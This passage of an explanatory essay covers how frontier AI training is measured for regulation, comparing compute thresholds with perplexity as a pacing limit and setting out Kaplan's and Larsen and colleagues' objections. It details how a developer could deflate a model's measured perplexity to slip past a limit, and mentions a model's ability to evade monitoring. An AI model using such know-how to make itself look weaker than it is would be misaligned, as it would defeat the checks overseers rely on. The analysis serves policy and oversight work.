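The industry comment argued in 2025 that there was no standard method for measuring training compute, so companies' totals might not be comparable. It asked the AI Office to support international work on a standard and, until one exists, to accept any robust estimate that the provider can explain. Erben and colleagues agree that no standard exists. They based their guidance on a 2024 paper from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, and describe that paper as a consensus among several leading developers.

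The complaint has substance. Suppose a developer assembles one model from ten others, each trained with 10²⁵ FLOP. Erben and colleagues would by default count only the largest, giving 10²⁵ FLOP. The Commission includes the compute used to train all the combined parameters, giving 10²⁶ FLOP. Two honest people following different guidance would therefore report totals that differ by a factor of ten, a gap that Erben and colleagues would treat as evidence of non-compliance.

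Checking does not have to wait for standards. The Commission has already decided many of the disputed points, including precision, recomputation and discarded synthetic data, and an official can check whether a provider followed those decisions. Standards can also take a long time to develop, and the TPC took eight years over a recent benchmark. The industry comment also asked for a higher threshold and for the removal of the synthetic-data rule, so its preference for flexibility was not purely technical.

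### Perplexity as a rival measure

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a different measure, perplexity, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pachocki argued that developers should use it to compare their models and to inform shared safety standards. They would agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross each one until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a set milestone. Pachocki published OpenAI's own record as a first step and admitted that this gave competitors a clearer view of the company's position.

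Perplexity is useful because it reflects better methods as well as more compute. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a commenter who thought it a much better guide than compute alone, since so much recent progress seemed to come from using compute more efficiently. McCandlish's figures for Claude support this view. Anyone with access to the model after its first training stage can also measure perplexity easily, using only a fixed sample of text that the developer hasn't trained on.

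Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own curve and called perplexity an excellent research tool, but saw three drawbacks to using it as the basis for a limit. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), describes them.

First, perplexity doesn't capture what a model learns in reinforcement learning, the stage after pre-training. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same perplexity, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of overall capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower perplexity than o3 but scores lower on capability, 137 against 149. A limit on perplexity would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

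Kaplan's second objection is that a developer can, with little effort, make the number worse without making the model weaker. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the deliberately crude example of a model that never produces the letter Z, which could still be extremely capable but would have infinite perplexity. Log perplexity is the average, over a text, of minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that came next. If the model gives even one of those tokens a probability of zero, the average becomes infinite.

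Anyone would notice an infinite score, but a small distortion could be enough to mislead the check. Suppose the developer makes the model give a probability of one in a billion to certain rare tokens, which make up one in a thousand tokens in the test. The natural logarithm of a billion is about 20.7, so log perplexity rises by roughly 0.02, about as much as OpenAI's best models improved in a whole year before 2026.

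The benchmark organisations learned to catch companies that made their products look better than they were. Here a developer would want its model to look worse, which is easier, just as a badly written program makes a fast chip look slow. Larsen and colleagues conclude that the limit would need either good faith or skilled auditors, who would read the training code and data and perhaps train the model a little further to bring out hidden abilities. Even auditors might disagree about what counts as gaming, for example if a developer had other reasons for changing how it splits text into tokens. Pachocki's post doesn't name anyone to settle such disputes. Larsen and colleagues still favour the proposal, because they expect others to notice flagrant cheating and think the standard could improve over time.

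The third drawback is that a limit on pre-training alone would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce unintended behaviour. Kaplan would also track a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

Perplexity may be a better guide than compute to what a model can do, but it is harder for outsiders to check. The companies that supply the chips, the electricity and often the data centre for a large training run have their own records, whereas a developer that degrades its model's perplexity leaves evidence only in its own code and data.
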